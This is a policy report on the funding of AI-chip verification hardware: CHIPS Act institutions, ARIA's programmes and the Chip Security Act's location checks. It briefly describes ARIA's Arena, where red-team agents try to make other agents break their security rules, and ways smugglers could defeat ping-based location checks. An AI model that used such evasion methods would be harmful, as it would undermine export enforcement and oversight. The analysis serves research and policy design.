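Commerce officials set up Natcast, a private non-profit, in 2023 to run the Center. Most of its money came from an agreement worth up to $6.3 billion that the Department of Commerce announced in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. By then, Natcast was planning three facilities. It eventually registered 200 companies and universities as members.

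On 25 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast's chief executive that the agreement was invalid. Lutnick (2025) argued that the previous administration had broken federal law by establishing Natcast. He relied on a Justice Department opinion that officials may not create a corporation to act as a government agency unless a law specifically allows it. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Justice Department had informally told the Biden administration that the plan was lawful. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for people loyal to the former president.

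Natcast laid off its staff and shut down that September. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to leases and other closing costs.

The dispute had little to do with chip security, but it removed the organisation that CNAS had hoped would issue a call for HEM research. Zhang spoke to five people who had overseen Natcast or served on its board, and some of them feared a more lasting loss of industry cooperation. Companies had spent years helping to plan the Center, and one former official expected that many would not work with a replacement. These sources had reason to defend their own work, but their worry is plausible. A verification programme would need the same companies to share designs, factory data and staff.

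Commerce then ended the $285 million manufacturing institute in December 2025 and one of the three packaging awards in April 2026. Together with Natcast's $7.4 billion, these add up to almost exactly the $7.8 billion in cancelled awards.

### Magnets, light sources and quantum computers

In September 2025, Commerce replaced the separate programmes with a single open call for proposals. By mid-July 2026 it had made three final awards:

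| Company | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Using AI to find new materials for chip manufacturing |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments |
| xLight | $150 million | A new light source for printing the smallest circuits |

Judging by the stated purposes, none of this $900 million is for security. The award to SandboxAQ, a Californian company, is larger than everything NIST had spent on its metrology projects by the end of 2025. *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Act Award for AI-Driven Semiconductor Material Development* (Jamison, 2026) lists four areas of work: process chemicals without PFAS (a group of long-lasting pollutants), catalysts, magnets without rare earths, and batteries. The award is meant to reduce dependence on foreign materials. SandboxAQ also has a separate Pentagon contract to support post-quantum cryptography.

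Commerce has also announced nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, totalling about $2 billion. It was taking or planning to take shares in all 12 companies. GAO could not tell from Commerce's public statements how any of these awards would serve the four programmes Congress had set up.

By GAO's count, Commerce had spent only $506.8 million of the $11 billion, and about two thirds of that spending was on NIST's own research. Even if the preliminary quantum awards go ahead in full, about $7.6 billion will be neither spent nor promised to the new companies, although continuing projects and running costs will use part of it.

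In April 2026, Commerce issued a new charter under which it will run the Center itself. A month later, officials told GAO that they had not yet involved the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation, although the law requires all three to take part. In August, GAO asked for a detailed plan within a year, and Commerce agreed. As of late 2026, no one appears to have announced replacements for Natcast's three facilities.

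### What could a verification project still use?

Advocates of AI chip verification had looked to these bodies for three things that a university or small non-profit can rarely get alone. They wanted production lines that would make a few experimental chips, packaging plants that would enclose them, and regular contact with the companies whose accelerators the new parts would have to fit. Few of these remain available:

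| Asset | Possible use in verification | Position in 2026 | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototyping and packaging site, Arizona | Small chips and protective packages | Cancelled before it was built | No one |
| Advanced lithography centre, Albany | Features for the newest accelerators | Federal award of $825 million cancelled; the complex, which dates from 1997, remains | Its owner and partners, without the Center's access scheme |
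| Design centre, California | Shared design tools | Cancelled | No one |
| Natcast's 200 members | Agreement on common designs | Organisation closed | No one |
| Packaging awards | Better substrates | One cancelled, two undecided in July | The companies and university that hold them |
| NIST's measurement projects | Inspecting chips | 64 continuing, one complete | NIST staff and collaborators; others can use published data |
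| Microelectronics Commons | Prototypes of secure processors | Hubs appear to be continuing | Mainly teams with Pentagon funding |

The Arizona site would have been the most useful. It was planned next to Arizona State University's packaging project, so a team could have made a chip and tested its package in one place. The Albany centre, the most expensive of the three, was the least relevant to a small verification chip because its machines print the finest circuits available, which a chip made on an old process would not need.

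Money is still available through NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), which accepts proposals until September 2029 from American companies, universities, non-profits and, in some cases, federal laboratories. It repeats the 2021 law's phrase about metrology for security and mentions "provenance and security standards" as a possible subject. Foreign partners may join as subcontractors unless they come from a country the United States treats as an adversary. This rule would exclude a joint project with China.

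A project must have a budget of at least $10 million, and Commerce may demand shares, royalties or licences in return. According to Zhang, NIST staff strongly recommended that every applicant propose a financial return. That would be hard for a company whose main product was a network tap or a guarantee processor, because its only large customers might be governments that had signed a verification treaty, and no such treaty exists yet.

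A Chinese inspector would also have even more reason to distrust verification equipment if the American government owned part of the company that made it. The same concern applies to ordinary chip makers, since the Commerce Department took a 9.9% stake in Intel in August 2025. Open designs and random inspection would reduce the problem, but equipment developed under an award that required shares would still start at a disadvantage.

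### A shared record of where chips have been

The most promising security work still under way at NIST is on traceability, which means tracking chips from design to disposal. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that companies at an April 2025 workshop named traceability as their top goal for the coming year and for 2028–29. NIST held a second workshop in January 2026 and planned to start building a prototype around mid-2026. It will probably hold another workshop on the results in spring 2027. Several companies have asked the CHIPS research office to fund such work.

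A treaty register of AI chips needs much of what the companies discussed. The group that included large cloud companies wanted to agree within six months on the minimum information to record about each chip, then test the system and estimate its cost. Google and Microsoft gave presentations. AMD, which designs accelerators, and Micron, which makes memory for them, joined a panel. Lightman and colleagues list neither NVIDIA nor TSMC among the speakers and panellists, and the register would have little value without those two companies.

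The participants also set limits that would weaken a register. Few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, and they were reluctant to share proprietary data. They did not agree on who should pay. These positions are reasonable for companies trying to catch counterfeits, because each can keep its own records and share a few facts when a part looks suspicious. A treaty verifier, however, would need a complete count that included chips nobody had flagged.

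The traceability system could therefore help show that a chip is genuine and registered, and make it harder to divert new chips to an undeclared site. It would work best against dealers and smugglers who lie to honest manufacturers. Like the ledger planned for AISS, it could not prove that manufacturers had entered every chip. To check that, inspectors would have to compare the records with something the manufacturers did not control, such as wafer counts at the factory or memory shipments from another country.

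### Could these institutions have built the missing parts?

A small verification chip did not need the new facilities, because commercial foundries could already make it on an old process. The institutions might have contributed more to tamper-responding packages for accelerators. Such a package has to fit a sensing mesh, over a kilowatt of cooling and fast connections in one enclosure, and developers have to build enough copies to learn how often it fails. Packaging researchers have the right equipment for this work, and accelerator companies nearby could have objected if the enclosure made their products impractical.

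The programmes had ample money for such work. Leef estimated that showing a chip idea works in silicon would cost $20 million to $30 million, so the SandboxAQ award alone would have paid for about 17 to 25 attempts. Security projects remained rare because the institutions chose work that would strengthen American manufacturers, and those manufacturers mostly wanted higher yields, cheaper prototypes and reliable supplies of materials.

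Even a well-funded packaging project would have needed a team paid to break the result, and the institutions' published plans did not include one. Engineers can measure yield and cooling on a production line, but to learn how well a package resists a state laboratory, they need skilled attackers to spend months on it. DARPA included a red team in TRUST and held a bug bounty for SSITH. Commerce could add a similar test to its open call without changing the law, since security is already on the list of subjects.

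## Is any of ARIA's work in Britain aimed at AI hardware?

ARIA, the British agency modelled on DARPA, has paid for work on verifying AI chips. The clearest example is the FlexHEG study, which produced a design on paper. ARIA also plans to pay people to attack the technology it funds, which the CHIPS Act institutions left out of their published plans, but the attackers will target AI agents rather than chips. The racks of experimental AI hardware it is building are meant for finding cheaper ways to run AI models.

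### How a programme director chooses

According to ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, the agency looks for subjects that would be important if they worked out, that few people are exploring, and that are ripe for new talent or money. AI chip verification seems to qualify, but a programme director would have to choose it. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. They define a vision, fund a set of projects, drop the ones that aren't working and put more into the promising ones.

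ARIA can award funding quickly. It opened the first call of its Scaling Trust programme on 10 February 2026, gave applicants six weeks, promised decisions by 1 May and required signed contracts by 12 June. Experts inside and outside ARIA review the proposals, but the director recommends which ones to fund and considers how they fit together.

A standards body such as NIST has to write guidance that many companies will accept, so it holds workshops and publishes drafts for comment. This process is slower, but the resulting guidance lasts longer, and NIST's 2018 firmware guidance is still in effect. Verification would need both kinds of institution, one to take a chance on an unproven enclosure and another to turn a successful design into a specification.

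ARIA can also abandon a subject quickly. It planned to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. It then cancelled the plan because AI was advancing faster than it expected, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. An eight-year effort like the one Ansari describes would need support from at least two successive directors.

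### Agents that don't trust one another

Scaling Trust has a budget of £49.8 million. ARIA expects that AI agents will negotiate and trade on people's behalf, often with agents whose owners want something different. The programme's thesis, which sets out its reasoning, includes a comic in which a user asks an agent for a sandwich. The agent holds an auction among local bakeries, arranges a drone delivery and checks that the bread has a physically unclonable tag.

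| Track | What ARIA funds | Planned awards |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Public competitions between agents | £8 million in initial prize money |
| Tooling | Open-source agents and components | Four to six teams, £200,000 to £2 million each |
| Fundamental research | Security theory and new physical security methods | Three research centres at about £2–3 million each, and 4 to 12 smaller teams |

In an Arena challenge, each agent receives a task and a set of security rules, such as which data it must keep private. It scores points for completing the task and for obeying the rules. Red-team agents have no task of their own and only try to make other agents break their rules. Winners must publish their agents to collect the prize money. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to launch it in early 2027.

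In one challenge under consideration, two agents earn points for finding the items that appear in both of their private lists, and lose points if either learns anything else. A treaty verifier could use the same method to compare a list of chips it suspects were smuggled with another state's chip register. It would learn which chips appear in both, without seeing the rest of the register or revealing its other suspicions. The method could not show whether the register was accurate.

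The tools are meant to turn a user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, design a protocol to carry it out, and report what happened. ARIA requires open-source licences for the software, so two rival states could at least read the code.

### Is an AI accelerator in scope?

The part of Scaling Trust closest to chip verification is its research on "cyber-physical primitives", the call for proposals' term for basic security methods that rely on physical or biological properties. The topics include sensors whose readings others can authenticate, PUFs as roots of trust, and tamper-resistant hardware. ARIA expected to fund one research centre in this area, with 4% to 6% of the programme's budget, and possibly some smaller projects.

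ARIA does not list verifying AI accelerators among the programme's goals. Its answers to applicants' questions confirm that hardware security research is eligible, including work on new kinds of tamper-resistant hardware. But ARIA warns that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals focused too heavily on safety will be at a disadvantage. It also wants new physical methods to help agents coordinate, and refers work on methods that don't to a separate call for small grants.

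Under these rules, a team could probably win funding for a tamper-resistant power meter that signs its readings, if it presented the meter as a sensor for agents. The same meter could later help check a data centre's declared work. A proposal to check whether a state had obeyed a cap on training would be much harder to fit within the rules.

The agents might need to prove facts about the chips they run on. An agent's promise is more believable if it can prove which program it is running, and ARIA wants to study such commitments. The proof could use remote attestation, as a treaty would. However, ARIA recommends today's secure hardware only for low-stakes deals or as one layer of protection among several, because its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. A treaty between rival states is a much more demanding use. The thesis also cites research on using an ion beam to extract secrets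 from a chip's antifuses, a type of permanent memory, so ARIA is aware of what an attacker with a laboratory can do.

The first version of the thesis, from November 2025, listed "commitment devices", which make a promise binding, and work on regulation and policy as subjects ARIA did not expect to fund. ARIA removed the list in February 2026, which makes it less clear what it will fund.

### Small grants for early ideas

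Before launching Scaling Trust, ARIA funded 14 short discovery projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* offered up to £20,000 for each, or at most £280,000 in total. Judging by ARIA's listed titles, none was about AI chips. The closest was a University of Cambridge review of cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data. A chip register could use the same technique. Most of the others dealt with agents, robots or security theory.

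ARIA now accepts applications for tools and fundamental research at any time and reviews them every quarter. It plans a second major call in mid-2027. The rules allow for hardware work, so an individual award could be more relevant to chip verification than the programme's stated goals are.

A separate call in June and July 2026 offered "opportunity seeds" of £10,000 to £500,000 for projects of up to three years. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists hardware and silicon security among the eligible fields and gives the expected number of awards as about ten. One sample question is whether changes to quantum states in a coating could provide unforgeable evidence of a break-in. Such a coating might one day protect an AI accelerator's enclosure.

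A seed grant could pay for early experiments on a coating, but not for much chip development. ARIA does not appear to have announced the winners.

### A testbed for cheaper AI

ARIA's largest investment in AI hardware is Scaling Compute, a programme with a budget of nearly £100 million. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) gives the programme's original target as cutting the cost of running large-scale AI by more than 1,000 times. The programme began in 2024 with 12 research projects. Its staff then saw that a new component could do well in the laboratory but lose its advantage once engineers added the memory, networking, power and cooling of a complete system.

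The Scaling Inference Lab is meant to test new hardware for inference (running trained AI models) at an early stage. ARIA is providing £50 million, and CommonAI, a community interest company, runs the Lab. The Lab aims to build a new experimental rack every six months, each based on one unproven technology. Users run real AI models on the rack, and the Lab compares the results with those of commercial systems.

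ARIA's *Scaling Compute* names a technology partner for each of the first four clusters. None is about verification, but each could make a verifier's job harder. The last column below is an inference:

| Partner | What the cluster tests | Possible difficulty for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Quettaflop AI | Running models on cheap or older GPUs by splitting the work into stages | Old chips with weak security features remain useful |
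| Callosum | Giving different work to different kinds of accelerator | Each kind needs its own approved firmware and way of counting operations |
| Oriole Networks | Switching data between chips as light | Network taps must work with optical links |
| Lumai | Computing with light | Inspectors need new ways to check the processor |

If these technologies succeed, useful AI hardware will come from more suppliers and include more old chips. It would then be harder to keep a complete register by watching a few factories.

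The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, promised the Lab at least another £20 million to test more companies' products in larger systems, so that investors and customers take less risk. The plan covers more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment, including £750 million for a supercomputer that combines different types of chip.

The plan also includes £18 million for a Hardware Security R&D Programme, which is less than 2% of the total. The programme covers memory security and helps research reach commercial products, continuing the direction of Digital Security by Design. Nothing in the plan covers checking how owners use AI chips, but it says public buyers can set security requirements for the systems they purchase. £400 million of the supercomputer money is for specialised chips, and a future government could use purchases like these to ask for verification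 features.

The UK government now labels the plan a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. ARIA still lists the £20 million and attributes it to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

### Could the Lab test verification equipment?

Neither ARIA nor the British government appears to have suggested using the Lab for verification, but the Lab's method would suit verification equipment well. The unproven technology it tests in a rack could be a network tap or FlexHEG's interlock instead of a new accelerator. The Lab could then test Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how much computing power encryption takes, and check whether monitoring equipment meets Cankaya's cost limit. ARIA also cites OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, as an example of what CommonAI's model and main contributors can achieve, so the Lab may have access to relevant security experience.

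A rack of 72 accelerators would be a good place to practise repairs. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, it would have about seven interruptions in six months, enough to test whether technicians could fix a sealed machine without giving its owner an easy chance to tamper.

A trial with 72 accelerators would be too small to measure the rate of rare false alarms. If all 72 ran in tamper-responding boxes for six months and no box wrongly erased its keys, that would be about 13,000 accelerator-days without a false alarm. The true rate could still be as high as one in about 4,400 accelerator-days, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million accelerators would have about 230 false alarms a day, each of which might disable an expensive chip. A treaty would need a much larger trial.

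The Lab also expects partners to match its support with money or technical work, which would be hard for a company whose product has no established market. The Lab's published purpose does not include attacking the hardware, so someone would have to pay a separate red team to do that.

### Proofs that both sides can check

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that began with the broad aim of giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a narrower focus since May 2026 on building open-source tools that help AI agents write formal proofs, and testing those tools on cybersecurity problems. A formal proof shows that a design meets a written specification in every case the specification covers, and a computer can check each step. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects on widely used software and hardware.

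This could help with FlexHEG's guarantee processor. Two states might specify, for example, that the processor's count of operations can never go down and that no data may pass through the interlock uncounted. An AI system could then write a proof that the design meets both requirements. Each state could check the proof on its own computers with its own software, so neither would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

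The states would still have to agree on the specification, and the proof would hold only under its assumptions, which ARIA asks the teams to state clearly. The proof would cover only the design, so the states would still need to inspect the finished chips and enclose them.

The programme's other link to chip verification is through its leaders. David Dalrymple directed it for almost three years before handing over to Nora Ammann in 2026, and remains a technical adviser. The two have proposed their own research programme for AI chip verification, which is not part of Safeguarded AI. None of the titles of the 22 theory projects listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* refers to hardware. When Ammann took over, ARIA expected the next phase to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics, so hardware may receive more attention under her.

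### Funded, adjacent and absent

| Position | Work | Claim it could help establish | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | FlexHEG study | Most claims about a declared chip, once someone builds the design | A state that owns the chip |
| Adjacent | Physical security research in Scaling Trust and the seed grants | No one has opened a device; a sensor's readings are genuine | Another party to a deal, often with little at stake |
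| Adjacent | Safeguarded AI | A verification chip's design follows its specification | Mainly hackers |
| Adjacent | Scaling Inference Lab | None directly, though it could show whether equipment works in a real rack | None |
| Absent from the stated goals | A working enclosure or interlock for accelerators, with a team paid to break it | No one has opened the chip; it did only the permitted computation | A state laboratory |

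The missing project would need to combine the Lab's racks, Scaling Trust's interest in tamper-resistant hardware and Safeguarded AI's proofs. Each programme has a different director, so one of them would have to take the project on, or a new director would have to propose it. ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for its next group of directors, who are due to start in May 2027.

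## How much of the needed technology will export-control enforcement produce?

Smugglers keep taking AI chips to China, so the American government already has its own reason to check chips after they are sold. In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring exporters to show that their chips had not been diverted. Such a law would give NVIDIA and its rivals a commercial reason to build some verification features. It would also treat whoever holds the chip as the suspect, like a treaty but unlike most of the defence programmes.

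### Where the chips go missing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. It can easily lose track of chips, because factories abroad make most of them and each chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is meant to include undetected chips as well. That many chips could fill one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

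*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace some of the routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Officials have also hidden tracking devices in suspicious shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But these devices only show where the packaging goes, and officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves.

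In July 2025, the White House proposed exploring location features on AI chips. Earlier that year, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

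### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the House defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Any of these could count:

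- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips.
- Location checks in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip.
- Any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that no one has diverted the chip.

The company statements that the text calls "attestations" are promises by people, not the signed machine reports described earlier. Only the location checks would push chip designers to use remote attestation. Commerce could vary its requirements by region and by company, so some exporters might comply with paperwork and visits alone.

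Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound and applies equally to treaty inspections.

Rehman also compares the March 2026 version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed, with the original. The deadlines grew longer and the duties weaker, and Huizenga's June text weakened some of them again:

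| Duty | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year, as far as practicable | Within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations allow |
| Make companies report failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year | Optional part of a rule due within one year |
| Study stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three years |
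| Require the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if suitable | Optional | Optional |

Under the June text, Commerce would send Congress its recommendations within 210 days and publish a draft rule within 270. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and met two further conditions, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

The study of stronger mechanisms is the closest the Act comes to a research programme. For each mechanism, Commerce would examine the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities. It would also estimate how much someone would have to spend to defeat the mechanism on a large scale, which a treaty verifier would want to know too.

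Where necessary, Commerce would also "identify and support research activities". The text's examples include updating threat models, tracing chips through their life cycle and compiling databases of existing practices. It provides no money for this research, and none of its examples involves building protective hardware or paying a team to attack it.

Other clauses limit what the research could lead to. The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to the chip, or any mechanism on chips inside the United States. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text is weaker than that, because it does not clearly ban Commerce from using its other powers to require one. Still, Commerce would find it hard to justify a tamper-response enclosure, which disables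 the accelerator when someone opens it. An enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering would fit the text much better.

### Nearly law, but without a final text

In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to include the Act in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chip-making equipment. Beijing denounced all three (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

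Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three chip bills. Faisal describes this as the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December.

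The Act is attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, so it will probably become law. However, its definitions and deadlines could still change. The R Street Institute, a think tank that has criticised the Act, complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that attaching it to the bill has cut debate short.

If the president signed the June version in December 2026, exporters would need basic mechanisms by December 2027. Commerce would finish its first study of stronger ones by December 2028 and could take until December 2030 to require them.

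### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

A location check works by timing a chip's signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2.

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. But a cheater could use a straight chain of radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the strict limit is the 1,500 kilometres given earlier.

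Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and an exporter says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A signal would make the round trip through a direct fibre in three milliseconds. Real cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so a reply from Kuala Lumpur might take 10. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre or 17 by radio. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but the chip could still be anywhere in peninsular Malaysia or most of Sumatra.

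Each extra millisecond of delay in a chip's reply adds 100 kilometres to its possible distance from the server over fibre. A congested network can therefore make a chip fail the location check even when it is where its owner says it is, though the server can reduce this risk by sending many signals and using the fastest reply. A smuggler could also blame congestion for a late reply.

A smuggler could put a relay in Kuala Lumpur that passes each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, but the reply would arrive too late because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

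The timing proves only that something with the chip's secret key is nearby. If someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the reply in time while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would need to extract 1,000 of them. That might cost more than the smuggler would earn, but a state that wanted the chips for a secret project could afford the loss.

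A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it doesn't reply to the location check. The missing reply is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't reveal where the chip is. The rule would have to treat repeated missed replies as a failed check, while allowing time for repairs.

More servers give a better estimate of the chip's location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Even so, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

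### "Potentially infeasible" or "of course we can do this"?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put anything in writing (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

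Foster sponsors the bill, so his account alone would not be enough evidence. But on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

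Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so a basic location check is feasible. But that is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, and NVIDIA has given no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The company also has not shown that the software works against a customer who attacks it.

Cost does not look like a serious obstacle. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed delay-based checks in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and found that a software version would be fairly cheap. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is well above the estimate Ansari cites, but even the top of the range is only the price of about 400 H100s.

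CSET compared pings with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on a chip's network connections. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

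This supports using pings as the cheaper way to find suspicious cases. Feldgoise still called their limitations serious and recommended inspections to follow up on leads. CSET's criteria are also stricter than the Act's. A company's own inventory might satisfy the Act, but the researchers found that inventory software was not secure enough.

Industry also objects that customers might trust the chips less. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports NVIDIA's argument that hackers could exploit any backdoor. A chip can send a signed reply to a ping without a backdoor or a kill switch. Foreign buyers might still dislike a chip that reports to the U.S. government, and some might prefer a Chinese alternative once one is good enough.

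Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the separate criticism that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres without moving any hardware. Location checks cannot address this remote access, so the AI Overwatch Act and new Commerce rules target it.

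### What would carry over to a treaty?

The Act would help most with the claims that a smuggler and a treaty cheat would both have to falsify:

| Claim about the chip | What export enforcement could supply | What a treaty would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| It is genuine and registered | Signed identities; possibly a record of exported chips | Chips in the United States and most Chinese-designed chips |
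| It is where the owner says | Pings and audits | Protection against a state that extracts keys |
| It runs approved firmware | Wider use of signed reports | Firmware that both states have reviewed |
| It did only the permitted computation | Nothing | Counters, taps or interlocks, and software to check the work |
| No one has opened it | A study of tamper protection; possibly reports of tampering | A tested enclosure |
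| There are no undeclared chips | Leads on exported chips that disappear | A search for secret stocks and factories |

The record of exported chips could become the start of a treaty register. The Act lets Commerce store each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman argues that this should be compulsory because the records would later help with treaty verification. The case is strong, since reconstructing years of sales afterwards would be much harder than keeping records from the start.

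Two states could also share the ping system at little cost. Checking a signature takes only a public key, so each state could run its own servers. NVIDIA would have to enable the feature on American chips too, but it could probably use the same firmware. The system's poor accuracy would matter more here than it does for catching smugglers, because a ping could show that a chip had not left Malaysia but could not distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city.

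A larger gap is that export-control enforcement does not provide for mutual inspection. Under the Act, the United States checks chips in other countries, but China gets no right to check chips in the United States. American officials and companies would decide which evidence counts, and the U.S. government would hold the records. A treaty would need to give both sides the same rights, including enough access to the system to know that neither had altered the results.

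Export enforcement could also lose its purpose before the harder technology is ready. The US government has already allowed some sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, and legal sales reduce the demand for smuggled chips. Transformer quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as saying that location checks make sense only while the government wants to restrict China's access to chips.

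Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence before they could connect, according to Newsroom America. This would be closer to FlexHEG's renewable licence and could support rules about how owners use their chips. But it would also be close to the kill switch that NVIDIA opposes, so Foster will probably face stronger opposition than in the fight over location.

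## Why is none of these programmes aimed at treaty compliance?

The founding documents of the older programmes deal with counterfeits, hackers, design costs and the strength of the chip industry. They do not include the aim of checking on whoever holds the chips, which the Chip Security Act would at least require exporters to do.

ARIA is a partial exception because it commissioned the FlexHEG study, though only as a design on paper. Classified programmes may also exist. Based on the public record, no government appears to have run an open programme to build and test hardware for checking an AI treaty. IFP, a Washington think tank, said in August 2026 that no organisation had a mandate to ensure such technology would be ready if governments soon needed it. By what it called optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the subject.

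### Most of the programmes came before the demand

The simplest explanation is that SHIELD, SSITH, AISS and Digital Security by Design all began between 2014 and 2019, when there was little discussion of how to verify limits on AI. In February 2021, *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) still reported that few practical mechanisms were available. Its own proposals were mainly for machines such as military drones. An inspector would examine only the parts of a drone that control its weapons, to check that no AI could give the order to fire, and the rest of the drone would stay secret. Afterwards, a sensor would monitor the radio emissions from the drone's electronics for changes. These proposals would have given programme managers no reason to redesign a data-centre chip.

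The dates cannot explain why the CHIPS institutions and Scaling Trust aren't aimed at treaty compliance, because governments planned them later. For these, the lack of a customer probably matters more. Robert Sproull, who directed ARPA (now DARPA) from 1963 to 1965, said in the DARPA interview *Dr. Robert Sproull* (2006) that getting an invention from a research contract into use was harder than developing it. ARPA therefore tried to work through the Army, Navy or Air Force, because a service that had managed a project was more likely to use the result.

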